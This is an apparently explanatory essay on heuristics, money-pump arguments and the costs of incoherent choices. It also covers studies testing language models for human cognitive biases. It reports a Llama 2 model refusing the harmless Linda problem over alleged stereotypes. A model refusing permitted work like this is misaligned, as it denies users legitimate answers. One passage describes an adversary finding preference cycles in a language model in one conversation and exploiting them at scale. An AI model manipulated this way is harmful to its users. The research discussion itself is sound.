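The contests compared take-the-best with methods that had learned from a few dozen examples. A large language model has learned from trillions of tokens, so the variance argument is weak for anything common in that text. In the made-up example, the fuller model wins by 4.1 to 1.6 after a tenfold increase in data, and language models have far more than ten times as much. A fuller model also does not always have the higher variance, since very large networks often predict well even with enough adjustable numbers to memorise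 their training data. A network can also acquire its own useful prior by training on realistic tasks.

Gigerenzer and Brighton concluded that a mind is better off with a toolbox of specialised rules than with one general-purpose method, but they tied this conclusion to sparse data. Breadth also matters. Schurz and Hertwig (2019), in *Cognitive Success*, propose judging a way of reasoning by both how accurate it is where it applies and how widely it applies. Take-the-best with nine city cues does well on accuracy but poorly on breadth, because it can only compare German cities.

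Data about the case at hand may still be scarce. A model trained on most of the medical literature may be given only three sentences about the patient. Or the situation may have few precedents, such as a new kind of fraud or a market that opened last month. The model's training then supplies the prior, and the problem is how much weight to give the few new facts. Take-the-best solves the same problem by looking at one cue. Parpart and colleagues' results suggest that some intermediate weighting would usually be best, if the model can find it.

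Changing environments are a harder problem because more data from the past does not fix them. Suppose the world in the made-up example changes after training. The fuller model has learned details that no longer hold, which adds 3 to its squared bias, while the simple rule's cue still works. The fuller model's error rises from 1.6 to 4.6, so the simple rule again has the lower error, at 4.1. How often this happens in practice depends on which relationships change, and the contests on German cities provide no evidence about that.

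Computation is also limited. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, and a reasoning model can do more only by writing more, which takes time and money. A shortcut that is nearly always right may therefore be sensible for a routine question, but only where the saving is worth more than the lost accuracy. Saving a few words of reasoning doesn't justify breaking the conjunction rule in a medical diagnosis when those words would have caught the mistake.

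The variance argument is an even weaker defence of answers that change with irrelevant details of wording. Take-the-best predicts well because it ignores most of what could change its answer. A model that answers differently when someone rephrases the question is responding to more of its input.

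## What inconsistent choices cost

The contests between take-the-best and regression tested only accuracy. Defenders of the rational-choice norms argue separately that coherence matters because an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money, in the worst case repeatedly. If this happens to real people, a rule that produces inconsistent choices has a cost that the contests did not measure.

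### Coherence and correspondence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond brought the distinction between coherence and correspondence into the study of judgment. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, traces the distinction to two philosophical theories of truth. A belief is true under the correspondence theory if it matches the facts, and under the coherence theory if it is consistent with other beliefs.

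Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, give an example in which the two standards lead to different judgments. A person who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives the opposite a probability of 1%, is coherent because the numbers add up to 100%. A person who is 99.9% sure that HIV does cause AIDS, and gives the opposite 1%, is incoherent but far closer to the truth. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki acted on a belief like the coherent one, and the resulting delay in treatment led to about 330,000 deaths, according to an estimate that Arkes and colleagues cite.

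The two standards are still connected, because facts cannot contradict one another and so a set of entirely true beliefs must be coherent. Anyone who thinks that Essen is larger than Dortmund, Dortmund larger than Bremen and Bremen larger than Essen has made a mistake, and we can know this without checking the cities' populations. Incoherence is therefore good evidence of error in factual beliefs, which is how Kahneman and Tversky used it. But it does not show which belief is false, and coherence alone is weak evidence that any of the beliefs is true.

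The same ability can look good or bad depending on the standard used to judge it. Kahneman and Tversky compared people's use of base rates with Bayes' rule and found that people neglected base rates. Dunwoody describes experiments in which he, Goodie and Mahan instead rewarded people for correct predictions and let them learn from feedback. When relying on base rates was 10% more rewarding than relying on another cue, people gave the base-rate answer 69% of the time. When it was 10% less rewarding, they gave that answer 26% of the time.

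Preferences are harder to fit into the scheme, because no fact makes a liking for tea correct or incorrect. In *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, Polonioli (2015) points out that psychologists have stretched "correspondence" to cover speed, survival and successful dealings with others. He prefers to contrast following rules with achieving goals. In his terms, the argument about money defends a rule by appeal to a goal, since nearly everyone wants to avoid losing money for nothing.

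### A sensible rule that goes in circles

Inconsistent preferences need not come from carelessness. Suppose a shopper compares three laptops by two scores, and higher is better on both.

| Laptop | Quality | Cheapness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 |
| B | 12 | 2 |
| C | 14 | 1 |

She takes the laptop with the higher quality unless the gap is under 3, in which case she takes the cheaper one. This is reasonable if the quality scores come from reviews that could easily be off by a point or two. Comparing the laptops in pairs, she chooses as follows:

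- A or B: the quality gap is 2, so she takes the cheaper one, A.
- B or C: the quality gap is 2, so she takes the cheaper one, B.
- C or A: the quality gap is 4, so she takes the better one, C.

Choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A violates transitivity. This happens because the gaps between A and B and between B and C are each small enough to ignore, but they add up to a gap between A and C that is too large to ignore.

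How much harm the rule does depends on how she values cheapness against quality. If a point of cheapness is worth two points of quality, all three laptops are worth 16 quality points, so it doesn't matter which she picks. If it is worth three, the laptops are worth 19, 18 and 17, so two of her choices are right and the third loses her two points. Either way, a shopper who buys just one laptop loses little or nothing.

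### The money pump

Her losses can grow if someone trades with her repeatedly. Suppose she has reserved laptop A but not yet paid for it, and the shop charges $1 to change a reservation.

1. The shop offers her C instead of A. She prefers C, so she pays $1 and switches.
2. The shop offers her B instead of C. She prefers B, so she pays $1 and switches.
3. The shop offers her A instead of B. She prefers A, so she pays $1 and switches.

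She has the reservation she started with and is $3 poorer, and the shop can begin again. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a similar example with a job candidate and a corrupt dean. The candidate can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers the more prestigious post unless the pay gap is large, and he pays the dean $20 each time he swaps contracts. After three swaps he has his original contract back and is $60 poorer. Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational.

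The argument assumes that the shopper cares enough about each preference to pay for it, that her preferences stay the same throughout, and that she considers each offer without thinking about what comes next. The last assumption is easy to challenge. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave her with A after paying three fees. She would rather have C after paying one, so she stops after the first trade, having paid a dollar for something she prefers to A.

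Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers, which works even on a shopper who knows the offers in advance. She again starts with A reserved, and the shop stops making offers as soon as she accepts one.

1. She can pay $1 to confirm A immediately.
2. If she declines, she can switch to B for free.
3. If she declines again, she can switch to C for free. If she declines this too, she keeps A and pays nothing.

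She knows she would accept C at the end, because she prefers it to A. Declining B would therefore get her C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Declining the first offer would then get her B, and she prefers A to B even with a $1 fee. So she pays a dollar to keep a reservation she could have kept for free.

She could still avoid the loss by resolving at the start to refuse every offer, and then refusing C even though she prefers it. Gustafsson denies that this is rational, because he thinks only the options still open should guide a choice. She could also say that paying for A is worse when she might have had it free, so the first offer is a different outcome from "A with a $1 fee", and one she likes less than B. Gustafsson replies that if people can redescribe outcomes as finely as they like, no choice ever violates transitivity. He counts two outcomes as different only if it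 is rational to care about the difference. This seems the right fix, but it creates a problem for his side of the dispute, because nobody can then tell whether a set of choices is coherent without first deciding what is reasonable to care about.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that philosophers dispute both steps of the classic argument, that cyclic preferences lead to exploitation and that exploitation implies irrationality. He adds that the argument covers only cycles of strict preference. Someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but prefers A to C, violates transitivity without having such a cycle.

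### The search for victims

Gustafsson's argument requires only that the shopper could lose money in some possible situation. Arkes and colleagues searched the literature on one norm after another for evidence of whether people actually lose money this way.

Researchers found 107 articles that discussed transitivity together with money pumps or Dutch books (sets of bets that lose money whatever happens). None showed that anyone had been continually exploited through intransitive choices among three or more options.

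They then looked at preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. The classic experiment uses these two bets:

- a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1;
- an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

Many people would rather play the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one. A trader can exploit this. Suppose someone prefers ticket A to ticket B but values A at $3 and B at $5. The trader sells her B for $5, swaps it for A, which she prefers, and buys A back for $3. She has lost $2 and has no ticket. (This assumes that she would pay as much for a ticket as she would demand for it.)

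Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, only four tested whether the reversals cost people anything. In an experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, people reversed their preferences 33% of the time at first. When a trader exploited the reversals, the rate halved after three rounds and was below 5% after the ninth. In Chu and Chu's study, reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two trades, and from 55 to 1 in a group with no limit on trades. Cherry and Shogren found that three rounds eliminated reversals in all but 2 of 54 participants. In the remaining study, by Joyce Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, people reversed as often as before, but the average cost of a reversal fell by 39%.

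When no one exploits the reversals, the results are mixed. Cox and Grether found that reversals dropped substantially over five rounds of an auction, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found no decline over six rounds with real money. People might fail to learn because the bets are so close in value. The safer one is worth $3.86 on average and the riskier one $3.85, so picking the wrong one costs about a cent. If other experimenters matched their bets as closely, their participants had little to learn from until a trader exploited the inconsistency and they saw themselves lose money.

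Arkes and colleagues found hundreds of demonstrations of framing effects, but only one group of studies that measured, even indirectly, whether the effects left people worse off. Students in these studies negotiated, sometimes for course grades. Positive framing usually led to more settlements, while negative framing could lead to higher joint profits. Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, sicker or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought one worth pursuing, an experiment in which people's hypothetical bets violated the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman's students had done the same when asked to bet on Linda, and a bet like theirs lowers expected winnings even if no trader exploits the inconsistency.

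Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. Only four of the 1,036 articles tested for a cost, and the rest cannot count as evidence against one. In those four, people changed their behaviour when a trader exploited it, and the obvious explanation is that they learned from losing money. The experiments are good evidence that people do not stay exploitable for long in a simple, repeated task. But they support the claim that incoherence can hurt people at least as well as they support the claim that it rarely does.

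### Consistent beliefs and accurate ones

Incoherence might also be costly because it goes with false beliefs. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, tested this on 133 men, 123 of them economists, at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. They asked about prostate cancer and the PSA test, a blood test that doctors use to screen for it. They told the men that, of American men in their fifties taking the test for the first time, 5% test positive and 2.5% have cancer. They then asked how likely cancer is after a positive test, and how likely a positive test is given cancer. By Bayes' rule,

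P(cancer | positive) / P(positive | cancer) = P(cancer) / P(positive) = 0.025 / 0.05 = 1/2.

Answers of 30% and 60% are therefore consistent, and so are 10% and 20%, whatever the true figures are. To measure accuracy, the researchers used two other questions, about a man's lifetime risks of being diagnosed with prostate cancer and of dying from it. The published estimates were 17.7% and 2.8%.

Among the 125 men whose answers could be scored on both measures, inconsistency and inaccuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.042). The 24 men whose answers fitted Bayes' rule exactly typically misjudged the lifetime risks by a factor of about 3.5, compared with about 2.5 for the others. The two least accurate men in the sample were both perfectly consistent. Inconsistency also did not predict who had taken the PSA test, but a doctor's influence did.

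The study by Berg and colleagues shows that economists can be consistent and badly informed, but it is weaker evidence that coherence is useless. Berg and colleagues measured consistency and accuracy with different questions so that one score would not mechanically affect the other. This mainly tested whether men who can apply Bayes' rule also know cancer statistics, and there is no strong reason why they should. The study cannot show how correcting an inconsistency would affect a man's accuracy. The sample was large enough to detect a correlation of one third reliably, but it could have missed a much smaller one.

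Evidence on whether people who choose inconsistently have less money is mixed. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used a large experiment to measure how closely each person's choices could be explained as maximising some utility function. An increase of one standard deviation in consistency went with 15–19% more household wealth. In the 2011 working paper, this link held after they controlled for income, education and family structure, and changed little when they added past income, risk tolerance and a personality test. But Arkes and colleagues cite an experiment by Berg, Eckel and Johnson, with more than 800 participants, in which people who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who did not.

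The result on wealth is more troubling for Gigerenzer's side because it concerns what people own outside the laboratory. But it is a correlation, which could arise because inconsistent choices cost people money or because careful people both choose consistently and save more.

### Accuracy against coherence

Arkes and colleagues go further and argue that incoherent choices can be the best ones available. In an example they take from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest declines the last apple in a basket but takes an apple if there are two. The extra apple reverses his choice between an apple and nothing, which breaks a norm of consistency, even though he is being polite in both cases.

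A more elaborate example, from Houston, McNamara and Steer, concerns an animal in winter. It burns one unit of energy in each period, can store up to 40 and dies at zero. There are three patches where it can feed, each with some chance of yielding two units in a period:

| Patch | Chance of food | Chance of death from a predator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.00001 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.00001 |

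When the animal has only two of the patches to choose between and its reserves are between 15 and 38, it survives best by choosing B over A, C over B and A over C. This is probably because it can return to the same two patches later. It can feed safely at A for now if the other patch is C, since C would let it recover quickly from a run of bad luck. If the other patch is B, it has to build up its reserves earlier.

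The guest and the animal in these examples each pursue a single aim consistently once we describe their options properly. Taking the last apple differs from taking a spare one, and feeding at A with C in reserve differs from feeding at A with B in reserve. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* similarly traces apparent irrationality to changes in the animal's state, which partly determines an option's value. The examples show that an observer who sees only the choices can mistake sensible behavior for incoherence.

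The philosopher David Thorstad makes a stronger claim in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* (2024). He argues that agents with limited time and mental capacity often have to accept real incoherence to be more accurate. In one example, a car buyer insists on an automatic and then always takes the cheapest. Her choices are transitive, but she will buy a dangerous car to save a few dollars. If she instead compares safety whenever prices differ by less than $1,000, she will usually choose better, but her preferences can form a cycle, as the laptop shopper's did.

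The same can happen with factual judgments. Take-the-best picks the larger of two cities by the first cue that separates them. Thorstad suggests a more cautious version that goes on until one city is ahead by two cues. Suppose the cues, in order of validity, take these values:

| Cue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third, fourth and fifth | 2 | 1 | 0 |

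C beats A on the first two cues, so the search stops and C wins. B and C each win one of the first two cues, and B wins the next two, so B beats C. A loses the second cue to B but wins the other three, so A beats B. At least one of these judgments must be false, because sizes cannot form a cycle. But a cycle over three cities of different sizes always gets one or two of the three pairs right, while a coherent ranking can get all three wrong. So an incoherent rule can be more accurate than a coherent one.

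Thorstad identifies two general sources of the trade-off. One is using different methods on different occasions. A shopper might compare two cereals carefully once, buy the winner by habit for months, and then compare them again. If her usual brand has slowly become smaller and more expensive, she will switch one week even though neither cereal has changed since the week before. She could avoid this inconsistency by never reconsidering, but then she would keep buying the worse cereal. The other source is complexity. Someone who follows a rule of consulting more information only when it seems necessary can end up using different facts in different comparisons, which is how the car buyer's cycle arises.

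One could object on mathematical grounds that coherence and accuracy cannot conflict. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain also 0.6. Her total squared error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If she moves to the nearest coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, her error falls to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. On many standard measures of accuracy, any incoherent set of probabilities can be replaced by a coherent set that is more accurate whatever happens.

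Thorstad replies that these theorems compare finished sets of beliefs and leave out the work of producing them. Correcting two beliefs about rain takes almost no work, so the forecaster has no excuse, but correcting a whole mind takes much more. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. Those 3,000 beliefs form 4,498,500 pairs, and checking them at one second per pair would take about 156 eight-hour days (they write "over six years", which appears to be a slip). Checking every pair would still miss some conflicts, because three beliefs can be inconsistent together even when each pair is consistent.

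The reply shows that a trade-off is possible, but Thorstad argues mostly from constructed examples and does not measure how often accuracy improves. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) provide some experimental support in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*. They found that intransitive choices can improve accuracy and reward when noise in the brain disturbs the decision process.

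In *Accuracy and Coherence*, a short summary of his paper, Thorstad concludes that we cannot infer irrationality directly from incoherence, since the incoherence may come from the best method the person could have used. That seems right about the method, but the individual choice can still be a mistake, as it was in the weeks when the shopper bought the worse cereal by habit. The defence also weakens as checking gets easier. Someone who sees all three laptops side by side, with time to think, has less excuse for circular preferences than someone who sees them months apart.

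### An adversary who looks for cycles

Ordinary markets may be a poor test of how much incoherence can cost. Shops usually offer everyone the same prices, and hardly any design a series of swaps around one customer's preferences. An adversary who could question one agent at length would have a much better chance of exploiting it. Twenty options make only 190 pairs. If the agent has a strict and stable preference in every pair, the adversary can find every cycle from its answers, and if there is any cycle, there is also one with just three options. The adversary then needs only three trades to lead the agent around it. The absence of victims in 107 articles is little reassurance, because few people have had the means or the motive to search for such cycles.

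An adversary does not have to rely on cycles, either. Researchers have trained adversarial neural networks to steer people's choices in simple laboratory tasks towards a target pattern.

Real agents have defences that the simplest version of the argument leaves out, such as refusing to trade or noticing that they are back where they started. The people in the four exploitation experiments mostly learned within a few rounds. Learning helps less when a decision comes only once, and Berg and colleagues note that many of the most important decisions do, especially in medicine. Learning also requires memory, and language models often start a conversation with no record of earlier ones. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that these models' preferences are intransitive beyond what random variation explains. An adversary could find a cycle in one conversation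 and exploit it in thousands of others, unless the model's developer or user noticed the losses and stepped in. The prospect of such losses is one reason some people expect advanced AI to become coherent.

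## Whether human biases found in language models are errors

Researchers have given language models many of the puzzles that Kahneman and Tversky gave to students, and often report that the models show the same biases as people. But an answer is an error only if it violates a norm that fits the question. Disputes about human biases were usually about which norm fitted, and this also has to be settled for each bias alleged in a model.

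### A borrowed standard

David Thorstad, who argued that accuracy and coherence can conflict, defends the models in *Cognitive bias in large language models*. Many philosophers doubt that norms of reasoning apply to language models, since the models may lack consciousness, voluntary control or any understanding of norms. Thorstad therefore says that a model has a cognitive bias if the same behaviour would be a cognitive bias in a human, which he calls a surrogate account. For example, people may overestimate how many women are on a list of names when the women are more famous than the men. If that is a bias in people, a model that does the same under similar conditions has the same bias.

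The definition assumes that people and models are not subject to radically different norms. Thorstad does not try to prove this, but he points out that his opponents must assume it too. If models were subject to very different norms, there would be little reason to look for human biases in them.

If the assumption holds, whatever excuses a person should also excuse a model in the same situation, but it is hard to decide when the situation is the same. A person who misjudges the list of names is relying on memory, while a model has the whole list in its input and could count. The model may therefore have no excuse for an answer that would be forgivable in a person.

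### The four-card task

Thorstad's first case is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an ace on one side, it has a two on the other". Only an ace without a two breaks the rule, so the logically correct choice is the ace and the seven. Fewer than 10% of people choose these cards, and most turn over the ace and the two.

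Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed in 1994 that people are sensibly answering a different question, which is whether aces and twos go together in general. On their model, a person compares two hypotheses:

- dependence: P(two | ace) = 1
- independence: P(two | ace) = P(two)

The best card to turn is the one expected to reduce uncertainty between the two hypotheses the most. Oaksford and Chater measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ P log₂ P, which is 1 bit when the hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

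To see how this favours the two, suppose that 10% of cards have an ace and 20% have a two, whichever hypothesis is true, and that the hypotheses start out equally likely. Under dependence, half of the twos have an ace on the back. Under independence, a tenth do. So the chance of finding an ace behind the two is 0.3, and finding one raises the probability of dependence to 0.25/0.3, or 0.83. Finding none lowers it to 0.25/0.7, or 0.36. The entropies of these two states are 0.65 and 0.94 bits, so the expected entropy is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.94 = 0.85, a gain of 0.15 bits. The same calculation for each card gives:

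| Card | Does logic require turning it? | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ace | yes | 0.61 |
| Two | no | 0.15 |
| Seven | yes | 0.05 |
| King | no | 0.01 |

People choose the two most informative cards. The seven is less informative because aces are rare, so it would probably have no ace on the back under either hypothesis. If aces and twos were on most of the cards, the seven would be more informative than the two.

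In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) gave versions of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Chinchilla did fairly well with realistic rules, such as one requiring airline passengers flying abroad to show a passport. With arbitrary rules, such as one linking plural words to positive emotions, it did no better than chance. Thorstad notes that it made the logical choice at most about half the time, and in many conditions at most 20% of the time, and that it often turned the card corresponding to the two. He concludes that its choices fit Oaksford and Chater's model better than they fit logic, and that anyone who accepts this defence for people should accept it for Chinchilla.

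The details in Dasgupta and colleagues do not give much support to the view that the models' card choices reflect skilled probabilistic reasoning. There are six ways to pick two cards out of four, so a random guesser is right 17% of the time, and a score of 20% looks more like guessing. People who make mistakes mostly turn over the 2. Chinchilla's mistakes were split more evenly between the 2 and the king, which is the least informative card. The wording of one published example is also a problem, because it has a parent asking which cards to turn over to ensure that the children are following a rule. Logic is the right norm for that question, since a parent looking for rule-breakers has no use for a general estimate of how homework and video games go together.

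Thorstad also argues that Chinchilla could reason logically when it had reason to, because its answers became more logical after "five rounds of pretraining" with rewards. In fact, Dasgupta and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt before the question, with no rewards or further training, so the model's weights did not change. On the card task, the examples helped mainly with realistic rules, and accuracy on arbitrary and nonsense rules stayed low.

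His point holds better for a simpler task in the same study. Chinchilla had to complete sentences such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are...", and it tended to choose the ending that is true in the real world over the one that follows from the premise. After five solved examples about made-up things, it was nearly always right, whether or not the conclusion was believable. This suggests that the original mistakes came partly from misunderstanding the task.

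The results of a third task depended heavily on the exact question. When asked whether short arguments were valid, Chinchilla, like people, accepted about 90% of those with believable conclusions, whether or not the conclusion followed. On a probabilistic view of reasoning, prior belief should affect how confident someone is in a conclusion. But it is no reason to call the argument valid. When Dasgupta and colleagues instead had Chinchilla pick the conclusion that followed from two premises, it was right 70–80% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, and believability made little difference. People's violations of the conjunction rule depend similarly on the format of the question.

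A later version of the paper added four models and nearly a thousand people. All the models that scored above chance on the card task did better with realistic rules. One of them, PaLM 2-L, got more than 75% right with every kind of rule when the researchers scored answers by their raw probability, so even in that generation, not every model did poorly on arbitrary rules.

Thorstad also suggests that when reasoners as different as people and language models show the same apparent bias, they are more likely to have converged on a good solution than on the same mistake. But the models learned from text that people wrote, so they could have inherited people's mistakes, which weakens the argument.

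### Drug labels

Thorstad has a stronger case with a 2023 experiment in which Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng looked for availability bias. They trained GPT-3 to read a description of two drugs and assign one of five labels. Four labels were for different kinds of statement about an interaction, and the fifth, "negative", was for no interaction. In the data set, 85.2% of the cases were negative. Lin and Ng then replaced the medical terms in the descriptions with "N/A" and had the model label the result. They reasoned that a model with no information about "N/A" should give each label 20% of the time, and they counted any distance from 20% as bias. After training on all 25,296 examples, the model scored 52 points for "negative", meaning it gave that label to 72% of the emptied descriptions.

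As Thorstad replies, the model did have relevant information, because it had learned how common each label was. Someone who knows that 85% of cases are negative, and knows nothing else about the next one, should expect it to be negative. On cases like those in the data set, an even guess over five labels would be right 20% of the time, while always answering "negative" would be right 85.2% of the time. The even guess also depends on how the researchers happened to divide the labels. If they had merged the four kinds of interaction into one, the "unbiased" share of negative answers would have risen from 20% to 50%, even though the drugs were the same.

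This refutes the charge. Thorstad adds that the model, if anything, relied too little on its prior knowledge, since 72% is below 85.2%. That is true of the model trained on all the data, but the version trained on only 100 examples scored 77.7, which means it answered "negative" 97.7% of the time. Whether that is too often depends on the model's task. A model that reports probabilities should give "negative" about 85%, and a model that must name a single label does best by always naming the most common one, so 20% is wrong for both.

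A prior that suits one data set can do harm elsewhere. If a hospital used the model only on pairs of drugs that a doctor already suspected of interacting, far fewer cases would be negative, and a missed interaction could be much worse than a false alarm. Lin and Ng's score does not measure whether the rule fits its environment. Thorstad treats unrepresentative training data as a real but separate problem, already familiar to engineers.

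### Misleading code

In 2022, Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt looked for anchoring in two code-writing models, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that each give a function's name, an English description of what it should do, and a few examples of inputs with the correct outputs. Before each problem, they placed another version of the same function, which began with up to eight lines of a correct solution and ended with incorrect ones. Depending on the variant, the incorrect lines either printed some values instead of returning them or joined two values together as text and returned the result. Both models then solved significantly fewer problems, and they often copied some or all of the incorrect lines.

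Thorstad doubts that this is a bias. Tversky and Kahneman originally explained anchoring as a process in which people start from a number and adjust too little, and we cannot tell from a finished program whether the model did this. He adds that using an anchor is a fault only if the anchor is arbitrary, like the number on a wheel of fortune, or gets more weight than it deserves. The asking price of a house rightly affects what buyers think it is worth, because it carries information. The earlier code in the experiment was also informative, since its opening lines were correct. And the models had been trained mostly on code written in good faith, which gave them no reason to treat the earlier code as deliberately misleading.

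In an experiment where the earlier code always goes wrong, any trust in it lowers the score, even if the same amount of trust would be ideal in ordinary work. To show that the models trusted the code too much, Jones and Steinhardt would have needed to mix good and bad code in realistic proportions and compare how much the models relied on it with the ideal amount. Thorstad is right that they did not do this.

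But the prompt also contained a description and worked examples, which specify what the function should do. A programmer given a colleague's faulty draft could try it on the examples and see it fail. Trusting the draft may be a reasonable habit, but the resulting program is still wrong, just as Thorstad's shopper still buys the worse cereal in the weeks when she relies on habit. Thorstad's defence is also weaker for a reasoning model, which can work through the examples before it answers.

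### Framing effects

Kahneman complained that defenders of human rationality recognise only two kinds of error, "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Thorstad accepts that some alleged biases are real. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Thorstad, 2024) summarises the 2023 version of his paper, in which he conceded one of them.

The case comes from *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, in which Talboy and Fuller (2023) tested language models for a range of human biases. One test used Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. A second version describes the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people die for certain, and under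 the other there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. People tend to prefer the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Talboy and Fuller found the same pattern in the models' answers, and Thorstad accepted that the effect was both genuine and undesirable. Thorstad's revised paper drops this case and lists framing effects among the allegations that still need examination.

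Gigerenzer's defence of framing, that a speaker's choice of words carries information, is partly convincing here. The statement that 200 people will be saved doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200. But the defence is weak for a model that gives advice. An official who asks which programme to choose wants to know about the disease. If the recommendation changes with the official's own choice between "saved" and "die", one of the two recommendations is worse, unless the programmes are equally good. Whoever words the question can also steer the answer.

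### Mistakes that people do not make

Thorstad's three cases all concern answers that resemble human ones, so defences developed for humans can be applied to them. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, found that most of the models' wrong answers did not match the known human bias. They gave seven models twelve tasks from the psychology literature, including the Linda problem and two versions of the card task, and ran each task ten times.

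| Model | Right, with sound reasoning | Right, with faulty reasoning | Wrong in the human way | Wrong in another way | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 11.7% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 21.6% | 0.8% |
| Bard | 35.8% | 23.3% | 8.3% | 32.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 4.2% | 21.7% | 44.1% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
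| Llama 2 13B | 5.0% | 19.2% | 3.3% | 70.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.5% | 19.2% | 16.7% | 60.8% | 0.8% |

In every model, mistakes unlike those people make outnumbered the humanlike ones. For example, the smallest Llama 2 model was asked about a game show in which a contestant may switch from one closed door to another. It wrote that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, but answered that switching made no difference. Bard correctly wrote that an inspector had to turn over two letters, but then named only one. The largest Llama 2 model refused to answer the Linda problem, writing that the problem contained harmful gender stereotypes.

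Such answers are hard to defend. Oaksford and Chater defended people's card choices by finding a question that those choices answered well, but no question makes it sensible to derive one conclusion and state another. A person who did so would have made a mistake, so the surrogate account counts the model's answer as a mistake too, even though psychologists have no name for the bias.

The same model could also be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The wording and what the model had learned were the same each time, so neither a sensible prior nor a hint in the phrasing can explain the change. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi left the models at their default settings, which include some randomness, because that is how most people use them.

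They also gave the models versions of three tasks with added context or explanation, which makes the tasks easier for people. Only one of these versions, a question about the probability of having AIDS, was generally easier for the models, though not for the Llama 2 models. If the models had been making the same mistakes as people for the same reasons, the changes that help people should have helped the models more often.

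All seven models date from 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. Human-like mistakes may also be typical of models at a certain level of ability. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe a study by Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues that used trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Small models mostly gave odd answers, larger ones gave the tempting answer, and GPT-4 answered the great majority correctly.

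### Larger surveys

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) later tested many more models on newly written questions. For *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, they generated 30,000 tests of 30 biases, set in 200 management decisions, and ran them on 20 models. Each bias appeared in at least some of the models.

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases. They started from 220 scenarios, filled in each with 25 different sets of details, and wrote every one at five levels of detail, which made 27,500 prompts. Running some models at several settings brought the total to about 2.8 million responses. On average, the models gave the answer that the researchers had classed as biased between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time. The figures for five of the models, including both extremes, show how much the rate depended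 on the bias:

| Model | Availability | Framing | Risky choices | Representativeness | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 2% | 6% | 19% | 28% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 19% | 25% | 47% | 17.9% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 4% | 18% | 23% | 41% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5% | 40% | 34% | 60% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36% | 70% | 59% | 57% | 57.3% |

Knipper and colleagues write that larger size can reduce bias by up to 39.5%, which is exactly the gap in percentage points between o4-mini and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Those models differ in much more than size, including training to reason. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B allow a fairer test of that training, because they share a size and family. QwQ-32B, the reasoning model, gave less than half as many biased answers to the framing questions. Knipper and colleagues report that reasoning models had no comparable advantage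 on other biases, though in this pair the difference on representativeness is nearly as large.

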